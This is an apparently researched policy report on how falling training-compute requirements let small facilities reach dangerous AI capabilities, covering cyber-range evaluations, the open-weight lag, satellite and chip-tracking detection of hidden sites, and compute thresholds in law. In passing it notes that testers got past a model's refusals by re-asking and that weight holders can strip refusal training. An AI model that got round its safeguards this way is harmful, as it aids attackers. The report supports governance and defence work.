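The low case assumes a small model that matches GPT-4's exam scores but has much less factual knowledge. It uses the speed Nvidia measured on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small mixture-of-experts model. The middle case uses the threefold rate because DeepSeek-V3, which probably has about as much factual knowledge as GPT-4, implies a fall of 2.9-fold a year. Its 93 chips have more than enough memory for a model of 600 billion parameters. The high case assumes no further progress since 2024 and a developer who gets less than half of Nvidia's speed on the same model. Using Rubin would roughly halve the number of chips in each case and cut the power by about 40%.

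In the middle case, the facility needs about 270 times fewer chips and about 100 times less power than in 2022. Hardware and software account for a factor of about 10 in the reduction in chips, and lower training compute accounts for the remaining factor of 27.

Developers with plenty of chips build larger sites than this. Lockwood's *MAI-1* lists 35 billion active parameters and about 33.5 trillion training tokens for Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, or roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At Nvidia's best GB200 speed, 710 chips could do that much computation in 90 days. Microsoft used 8,192 chips, which would let it finish much sooner.

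### What the estimates leave out

These figures cover a single successful pretraining run. If final runs take 10–23% of a developer's research computing, as Denain and Wu found at three companies, the whole development programme in the middle case would occupy its 93 chips for about 13 to 31 months. The programme can also grow while the final run shrinks. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably used more compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's own training took less. OpenAI's research spending on compute rose by about 80% in 2025, to a projected $9 billion.

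Magic's figures show that the final run alone can greatly understate the compute needed to develop a model. Its three previous generations of large models used about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, 41 times as much as the run that it says matched DeepSeek V4 Pro. One GB300 rack would have needed about 21 months for those earlier runs, compared with 16 days for the run in the table. These figures exclude smaller experiments, in which Magic tested each proposed change by training three models, the largest with about 100 times the compute of the smallest. Magic hasn't published its recipe, so others can't avoid this work by copying it.

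The cases also leave out post-training, which used a negligible amount of compute for DeepSeek-V3. A developer who used as much compute for post-training as for pretraining would need twice as many chips or twice as much time.

The training text fits on a few large disks. At roughly four bytes per token, DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens come to about 60 terabytes. Collecting and filtering the text takes time and staff. A developer who uses an open-weight model to write part of the text also needs chips to run that model before or during pretraining.

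## When capabilities of concern would fit in a small facility

In late 2026, a site that can train a GPT-4-class model adds little danger, because anyone can download a stronger model. GPT-4 scores 126.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models in 2023 could do cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience, and by 2025 they had started to complete tasks that usually require ten years or more.

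The models that now worry governments and developers are from 2026. If training such a model took as much compute as the largest known training run, a one-megawatt site could train an equally capable model after roughly 1.5 to 2.7 years of further progress. Open-weight models will probably make the same capabilities available sooner, and someone who downloads a model needs no training facility.

### Capabilities that count as dangerous in 2026

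The best public evidence concerns cyberattacks. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access to them, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-guarded company.

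Some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions their point that GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That makes Mythos Preview less unusual, but it also means two companies reached this level within weeks of each other.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

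- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working exploits of every severity, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a file. OpenAI ran these tests itself, with access to the model's full cyber abilities.

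The biological evidence is harder to interpret. AISI's trends report found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, but building a weapon also takes materials and practical skill. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) concludes that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic still thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

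### How much compute these models took

Outsiders know very little about the compute behind the most dangerous models. Epoch AI gives no figure for GPT-5.5. In September 2026, Grok 4's was still the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of.

| Model | Released | ECI | Training FLOP | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
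| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.2 | – | – |

Grok 4's training compute is a poor estimate of the compute needed to reach its score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched that score less than seven months later with about 86 times less compute. The two scores have almost the same uncertainty interval, roughly 145 to 154. Part of the difference in compute arises because xAI used a lot of it for post-training, and Moonshot may have trained Kimi K2.5 on stronger models' outputs.

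Training a dangerous model from April 2026 could therefore have taken between about 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-5 took, and about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The upper figure assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4.

### A projection for one megawatt

One megawatt powers about six GB300 racks, or 432 chips. At Nvidia's measured speed of 1.65 PFLOP/s per chip, they would do about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 45 times larger than that. The time needed to close such a gap is

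years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(1.34 × a)

where 1.34 is the yearly gain in computing per watt and a is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. The table uses the three values of a that earlier estimates support best.

| Compute of the original model | Gap | Threefold fall | Sixfold fall | Tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 9 times | 1.6 years | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 45 times | 2.7 years | 1.8 years | 1.5 years |
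| 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 180 times | 3.7 years | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |

The period starts when the original model is released, because later developers benefit from every improvement after that. For a model released in April 2026 and trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the dates run from autumn 2027 to early 2029. A 10 MW site would reach the same capability 0.9 to 1.7 years earlier, between late 2026 and mid-2027.

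Because the requirement falls exponentially, a twentyfold uncertainty in the original compute (the first column) moves the date by only one to two years.

### Why the projection could be too fast

The projection assumes that a small team gets Nvidia's best speed. If the team got only Arcee's 230 trillion FLOP/s per chip, it would need another nine to seventeen months of progress.

Post-training is a bigger unknown. Much of a model's skill at long cyberattacks probably comes from reinforcement learning, and nobody has measured how fast the compute needed for it is falling. OpenAI describes one of its runs for future versions of Astra as a "large frontier RL run", so the compute used is no longer trivial. Post-training as large as pretraining would double the gap and add three to six months. AISI found that the later version of Mythos Preview did better than the one it tested first, so a developer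 can add dangerous skills late in training.

Small developers would also need suitable data. A model learns to attack networks by practising on realistic ones, and someone has to build these practice networks and check the results. Experiments before the final training run would add to the compute needed.

Dependence on scale matters less, because the projected run is about half the size of GPT-4's. But the fastest rates come from question-and-answer benchmarks, and the ability to carry out long cyberattacks may be harder to reproduce with little compute. In AISI's tests, open-weight models trail further on cyber ranges than on short tasks, which gives this some support.

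### Why it could be too slow

Followers catch up at more than tenfold a year by several estimates. At Scher's median of 16-fold, a 45-fold gap closes in 1.2 years, and at the weighted average of 57-fold, it closes in 0.9 years. Hardware may also improve faster than its long-run trend. Rubin does about 1.6 to 1.8 times as much training work per watt as the GB300, judging by its first test results and Nvidia's power figures.

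Published training runs are already close to what a one-megawatt site can do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. Six GB300 racks could do that in a little over five months at Nvidia's best speed, or about eleven months at the speed Nvidia measured on the smaller V4-Flash. On AISI's short cyber tasks, V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model from November 2025.

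So a one-megawatt site could, on paper, already pretrain a model with cyber skills that match the frontier of a year ago. The real requirement is larger, because DeepSeek's figure leaves out post-training and earlier research. V4-Pro also did much worse on the long attack "The Last Ones", where it performed below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model from September 2025.

### Open-weight models get there first

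Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on the ECI by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI. The lag on cyberattacks is a little longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, the model matched closed models released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

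AISI warns that these results don't predict how soon open models will match the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Later evidence is mixed:

- GLM-5.3 still lagged by six to seven months in October 2026, on Epoch AI's cyber score.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".
- CAISI and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, as The Decoder reports.
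- The evaluation company Vals found a narrower gap. A DeepSeek model met 73% of its objectives in simulated networks, against 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. These numbers come from Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian article that relays a report by WIRED.

The remaining difference in the Vals tests was in the harder scenario, where a model had to get from one company's network into another's. OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21.

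The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits. Closed models refuse many requests for exploits, so a developer who trains on their answers would collect few examples of that skill. If that is right, general ability will spread faster than the most dangerous abilities, and ordinary benchmarks will underestimate the lag in cyberattack ability.

Even a ten-month lag is much shorter than the 1.5 to 2.7 years in the projection. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker only has to run the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 1.6 TB at 8 bits each, so eight GB300s, with 2.3 TB of memory in total, could hold it and would draw about 17 kW. A 100-million-token attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

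Safeguards add little work for an attacker. AISI notes that anyone with a model's weights can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Developers also can't withdraw a model with dangerous abilities once they have published it.

### Using the lead to prepare

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that the largest developers' head start can give everyone else time to prepare, if those developers test their models thoroughly and tell governments what they find. A developer with a better model can also use it for defence, for example by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Even if other developers' models become equally good, the largest companies can run many more copies.

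Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She argues that the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, so permanently preventing its spread would require ever more intrusive controls. She recommends that governments instead use the buffer to make society harder to attack.

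The length of the buffer depends on whether the leading developers and their closest followers release their weights. Compute limits alone would give defenders a year or more before a one-megawatt site could catch up, but open releases have left them only four to ten months. Defenders have even less time if a developer overlooks a capability, because the buffer begins before anyone starts preparing.

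Companies have begun to use the time they have. Anthropic gave thirteen large US firms early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. These firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison group of Chinese firms, according to a study summarised in a post that Mediafax reproduces. The gain was only about 40% when the comparison group was other large non-Chinese firms. Anthropic also chose the participants, so early access may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI similarly limits its newest security model, GPT‑6 Cyber, to selected customers.

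Publishing a fix can help attackers by revealing the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So many critical flaws were disclosed that month that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise, but sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. A surge in disclosures could come from defenders finding more flaws as well as from attackers.

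Pilz, Heim and Brown accept that preparation won't always work, because some abilities favour the attacker so strongly that a better model doesn't help the defender enough. In their example, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They think governments may have to act early to restrict the spread of such abilities.

### Will small budgets catch up?

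Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that developers with modest budgets will end up close to the frontier. Their reasoning is that as a model approaches the lowest possible loss, each tenfold increase in compute improves it by less, so extra compute helps the leaders less.

In the equation that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to Transformers, avoidable loss (the loss above its minimum) is proportional to compute^(−0.093). A leader with 100 times a follower's compute therefore has about 35% less avoidable loss. If better hardware and methods give both of them ten times as much effective compute every year, each one's avoidable loss falls by about 19% a year. The difference in their avoidable loss then halves roughly every three years, even though the leader still has 100 times as much compute.

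Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the leaders to stay ahead unless performance reaches a ceiling. The disagreement is over whether a small difference in loss can still mean a large difference in what a model can do. They note that a slight advantage can be decisive in competitive fields, and cyberattack may be one. Reinforcement learning also weakens the argument for convergence, because it improves models in ways that prediction loss doesn't measure.

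It is unclear whether open models are catching up with the best models. Epoch AI put the lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, while AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities shrank over roughly the same period. If the gap closes, more people will have dangerous capabilities and defenders will lose the advantage of having better models.

### A method that needs little compute from the start

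Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that today's trends will determine when small groups can build dangerous systems. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that the most powerful AI will come from a method nobody has invented yet and will need far less compute than language models do. His main evidence is the human brain, which learns a great deal from much less text than a language model reads.

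In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's computing. Thirty years of computing at that rate is roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, which one GB300 rack could do in about three months.

If Byrnes is right, a small group could reach a dangerous capability before any large developer did, and there would be no adaptation buffer. The one-megawatt projection would also not apply, because it assumes that small developers follow large ones.

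The human brain is weak evidence about training compute, though, because the calculation leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped how the brain learns. Large developers could also adopt a new method that needs less compute as soon as they learned of it, and would get more capable models from it by using their bigger sites. Finding such a method might not take a large site. Developing the Transformer didn't take one, but other developers then spent years and vastly more compute turning it into GPT-4.

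## What size of facility outside observers can detect

Satellite images can reveal most AI data centres that draw more than about 10 MW, but smaller ones look much like ordinary buildings. A site just big enough to train a GPT-4-class model needs a few megawatts at most, so it would be easy to miss. Records of chip sales are a better guide to small sites, although they don't account for every chip already sold.

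The table compares four sizes of site with other users of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) equates 6 MW with about 5,500 US homes, and the table uses the same ratio.

| Site | GB300 racks | GPT-4-size runs in 90 days | US homes with the same draw | Other users with a similar draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 660 | 29 | 92,000 | Aluminium smelters, desalination plants, large cryptocurrency mines |
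| 10 MW | 66 | 3 | 9,200 | Paper mills, chemical plants, university campuses |
| 1 MW | 6 | a quarter of one | 920 | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 0.15 MW | 1 | 4% of one | 140 | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock equipment |

### Buildings and cooling equipment

Epoch AI recognises an AI data centre in satellite images by its combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Warehouses and factories can be just as large but rarely have all three.

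The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests what satellite images add to company announcements. In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman. A free, low-resolution image from the day before confirms this by showing a marked-out perimeter and disturbed soil. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. The steel frame seems to have been incomplete even in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

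The other case is xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The local utility had published a map showing two substations, with capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW. Satellite images show a third, about the same size as the larger one, which suggests roughly 300 MW in total. The utility's later statements are consistent with that total. Epoch AI's estimate from the cooling equipment was much wider, at 200 to 500 MW. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although local permits covered only 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

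Observers already knew about both sites. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Its method is meant for sites of at least 50–100 MW. The images can't show chips, racks or indoor chillers, and clouds can block the view. A recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so searching a whole country would be expensive.

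Epoch AI also usually starts from a tip. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. By November 2026 its database covered about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The rest isn't all hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But it warns that its search misses many sites below 100 MW.

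The main published estimate of the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect is about 10 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) bases this estimate on Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images. The program detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Because the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could be anywhere in that range.

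Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis can't establish a lower limit and that intelligence agencies may do better. They don't report how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centres. The United States has millions of commercial buildings, so a program that misidentified one in a thousand of them would raise thousands of false alarms.

Detection should become harder at around this size because cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water, make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW AI site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where an array of cooling towers looks out of place. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

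A 1 MW site typically uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A 100 kW site fits inside a 12-metre container and needs only the kind of packaged air-conditioning unit that 43% of US commercial buildings have. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures show only the outside of the building, and a government can refuse to let them fly over.

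Even some large sites lack the usual features. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power.

### Heat

Because nearly all of a data centre's power ends up as heat, thermal images can show whether a finished building is operating, which ordinary images rarely can. SatVu, which sells thermal images, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that the heat from chillers and substations shows when a site starts operating. Its HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can distinguish details as small as 3.5 metres. DataCentreNews UK reports that the company hopes a future group of satellites will pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

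Heat alone doesn't identify an AI site. SatVu plans to use the same images to monitor steel and cement works, which also run hot day and night. The 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings whose temperature changes little over the day, because the chips run and need cooling constantly.

A facility's heat signal shrinks with its power use, as a rough comparison with sunlight shows. The midday sun delivers about 1 kW to each square metre of roof. A 10 MW site in a 2,000-square-metre building gives off five times as much heat per square metre, and a 100 MW site gives off ten times as much heat in total as the 10 MW site. A single rack gives off about as much heat as the sun delivers to 150 square metres, roughly the roof of a large house. A 1 MW site falls between these cases, and its chillers would also resemble a hospital's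 in a thermal image. No one has published an estimate of the smallest site that thermal satellites can identify, and the Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging to future research.

### Electricity use

Data centres draw nearly constant power, while most commercial buildings use much less at night, so utility records can help identify them. At 100 MW, an observer may not need those records, because the transmission lines may be visible from space. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that public satellite images show the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need similar amounts of power, and considers it unlikely that any large data centre today relies on buried lines.

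A 10 MW load stands out in a utility's records, but the records don't show what the customer does with the power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined 10,275 MW, an average of about 75 MW each. Paper mills and chemical plants, like data centres, run day and night.

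At 1 MW, there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, and many hospitals, hotels and cold stores have similar loads. At 100 kW, a small AI site would not stand out among the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States. Scher and Thiergart think that even 5,000 H100s, at about 6 MW, draw too little power for power use to be a useful way of finding secret sites.

Electricity records are more useful when combined with images. A 10 MW load is unremarkable at a paper mill but suspicious in a building of 2,000 square metres. Using the records requires the utility's cooperation, which a foreign observer may not get. The records also leave out power that a site generates itself, as Colossus did, although its turbines were easy to photograph.

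### Permits, suppliers and staff

Large projects leave written records. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally require an air quality permit, and the application often states their number and power output. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records can point to an undeclared site. Social media posts and news reports can too, particularly if inspectors can follow them up.

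Staff can report things that satellites cannot see, such as whether their company follows the rules and which model it is training. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, because these methods have a strong precedent and can check many kinds of claim. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* lists legal protection for whistleblowers among four ways to verify what AI developers do.

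Koopmanschap and Barten expect these sources to reveal less as sites shrink, because small sites employ fewer people and attract less attention. A 100 MW project involves many contractors and officials, and a 10 MW one still needs a substantial electricity supply. At 1 MW and below, a handful of people could keep the machines running. Nobody has published an estimate of how likely an insider is to report a site of a given size. But the number of researchers needed to train a good model probably falls more slowly than the power needed, so insiders may remain useful when images and power records no longer are.

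### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should concentrate on tracking AI chips, because they think a government that already had 5,000 chips could probably hide the site that housed them. Tracking chips would also disturb fewer uninvolved organisations than inspecting every large data centre. In 2024, when Scher and Thiergart wrote, AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centre power use, so most inspections would be of sites without AI chips, including some that handle classified government work.

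They also argue that few companies can make the chips, and count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chip production. The UN board says the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, three firms make the fast memory that the chips need, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the site where its buyer installs it. Scher and Thiergart still recommend watching data centre construction as well, and say this may be enough where the monitored party isn't trying hard to cheat, as in domestic regulation.

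This approach works much less well for chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show which building it is in.

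The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a more optimistic estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group proposes a deal under which the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips from large sites and customer records. That would leave 1.5% of 20.2 million chips, or about 300,000, unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, they would be enough for almost 40 GPT-4-size runs at once.

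Sales records should easily reveal a buyer of the 48,000 GB300s in a 100 MW site, and probably a buyer of the 4,800 in a 10 MW site. The roughly 430 chips in a 1 MW site are harder to track, and ordinary record-keeping errors could hide the 72 in a single rack. An error of 0.01% in records of 20.2 million chips would be about 2,000 chips, enough to fill 28 racks.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. The UN board names it as a weakness of compute-based verification, along with the renting of data centre capacity in other countries, but doesn't estimate the scale of either. Koopmanschap and Barten note that diverting chips in transit gets easier as a violation requires fewer of them. Buyers can also stockpile chips legally before a rule takes effect, as DeepSeek and its owner did with the H800. At the failure rate in *FFTrainer*, a chip would typically run for 9 to 11 years before its first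 failure, so chips that escape an initial count could stay useful for years.

Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could check where known chips are by counting them and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. This could start immediately, but governments would have to let the inspectors in.

The alternative is to verify the chip's location remotely. Servers at known places send the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the servers measure how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 km of the server. Several servers can narrow this down to a region but not to a building. If someone extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place, and today's chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent this. The UN board expects it to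 take a few years to develop sophisticated on-chip checks and install them on enough of the world's chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden sites will be the first part of enforcement to fail, while tracking new chips and monitoring known sites should remain feasible. If every new chip were tracked, observers would need to search for hidden sites only once, when an agreement began. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) adds that rules must cover training spread over several sites as well as training at a single site.

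## What a falling requirement does to rules based on compute

Several laws apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, new models can have that capability while staying below the threshold, so the rules don't cover them. One threshold in EU law is 10²⁵ FLOP. If a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, an equally capable one would take less than the EU threshold in about two years if the requirement falls threefold a year, or in one year if it falls tenfold. This gap in coverage matters much more if lawmakers want to stop anyone from reaching a certain capability than if they want to monitor the most advanced developers.

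### Thresholds in force and proposed

| Rule | Status | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers must test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar duties |
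| Proposed treaty | No government has adopted it | 10²² FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Proposed treaty | As above | 10²⁴ FLOP | Training is illegal |
| Proposed treaty | As above | 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must be in a monitored facility |

The EU threshold creates only a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities". A developer can contest it with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The European Commission can also add models below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models,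 block market access*, 2026).

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still lists a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The article requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms or hardware improve. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although dozens of models were about to pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

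California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning towards its threshold, and its law places most duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A small company that matched an old frontier model would therefore avoid most of those duties even if its training compute exceeded the threshold.

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI propose the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to make it safe. They set the thresholds low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and they think setting them too high would be far worse than setting them too low. The treaty would make it illegal to train DeepSeek-V3 again.

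### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, the time until an equally capable model can be trained below a threshold is

years = ln(compute needed today ÷ threshold) ÷ ln(a)

The table applies this to a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column gives the number of GB300s needed to finish a training run of the threshold size in 90 days, at Nvidia's measured speed.

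| Threshold | Threefold fall a year | Tenfold fall a year | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1 year | 780 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years | 78 |
| 10²² FLOP | 8.4 years | 4 years | 1 |

Faster chips make a training run of any given size cheaper and easier to hide, but they don't bring a model under a FLOP threshold, because the run still takes the same number of operations.

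The compute needed to match some models has already fallen below the EU threshold, much faster than the table suggests. Training Grok 4 took fifty times the threshold, and within seven months Kimi K2.5 had matched Grok 4 with a training run below the threshold. GPT-4, a much weaker model, is above it. The comparison isn't exact, because EU law counts all the compute that improves a model before release, and Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2.5 may leave some out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so post-training that used only about 3% as much compute would push it over.

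### Moving the threshold

Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes an international agency that could lower a global compute limit to compensate for better algorithms.

A lower threshold would cover many harmless models. Lawmakers agreed on the EU figure in late 2023. To cover the same capability three years later, they would have to cut it to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP if the requirement fell threefold a year, or to 10²² FLOP if it fell tenfold. Many universities and startups could afford the 29 GB300s needed to reach the first figure in 90 days, and a single chip could reach the second.

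In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) instead recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their highest projection was that 2,007 models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP by August 2026, far more than a regulator could examine closely. They call lowering the threshold a last resort, partly because it would bring in old models that pose little risk. They also note that a capability can become less dangerous as people adapt to it, so regulators don't necessarily need to keep covering it.

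Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its size. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would keep the number of models covered manageable, but Kimi K2.5 would fall even further below the threshold, at about a ninth of it.

### Testing capabilities

Regulators could instead decide which models to cover by testing what they can do. EU law already lets a model qualify on benchmarks and other technical evaluations, whatever its training compute. Testing would cover efficient models like Kimi K2.5 and exclude old, inefficient ones.

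The main objection to relying on tests is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers can estimate training compute while planning a run. This is one reason Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider compute the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve oversight. By the time a test finds a dangerous ability, someone could already have stolen the model or used it inside the company. The MIRI researchers therefore want governments to stop dangerous training runs before they start.

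Erben and colleagues think a developer usually knows one to three weeks before pretraining that a model will pass the threshold, but can tell a regulator little about the model's risks at that stage. They recommend a first notice when the developer commits its chips, another after training and a third when the model is finished. Regulators would then use compute to decide which models to test.

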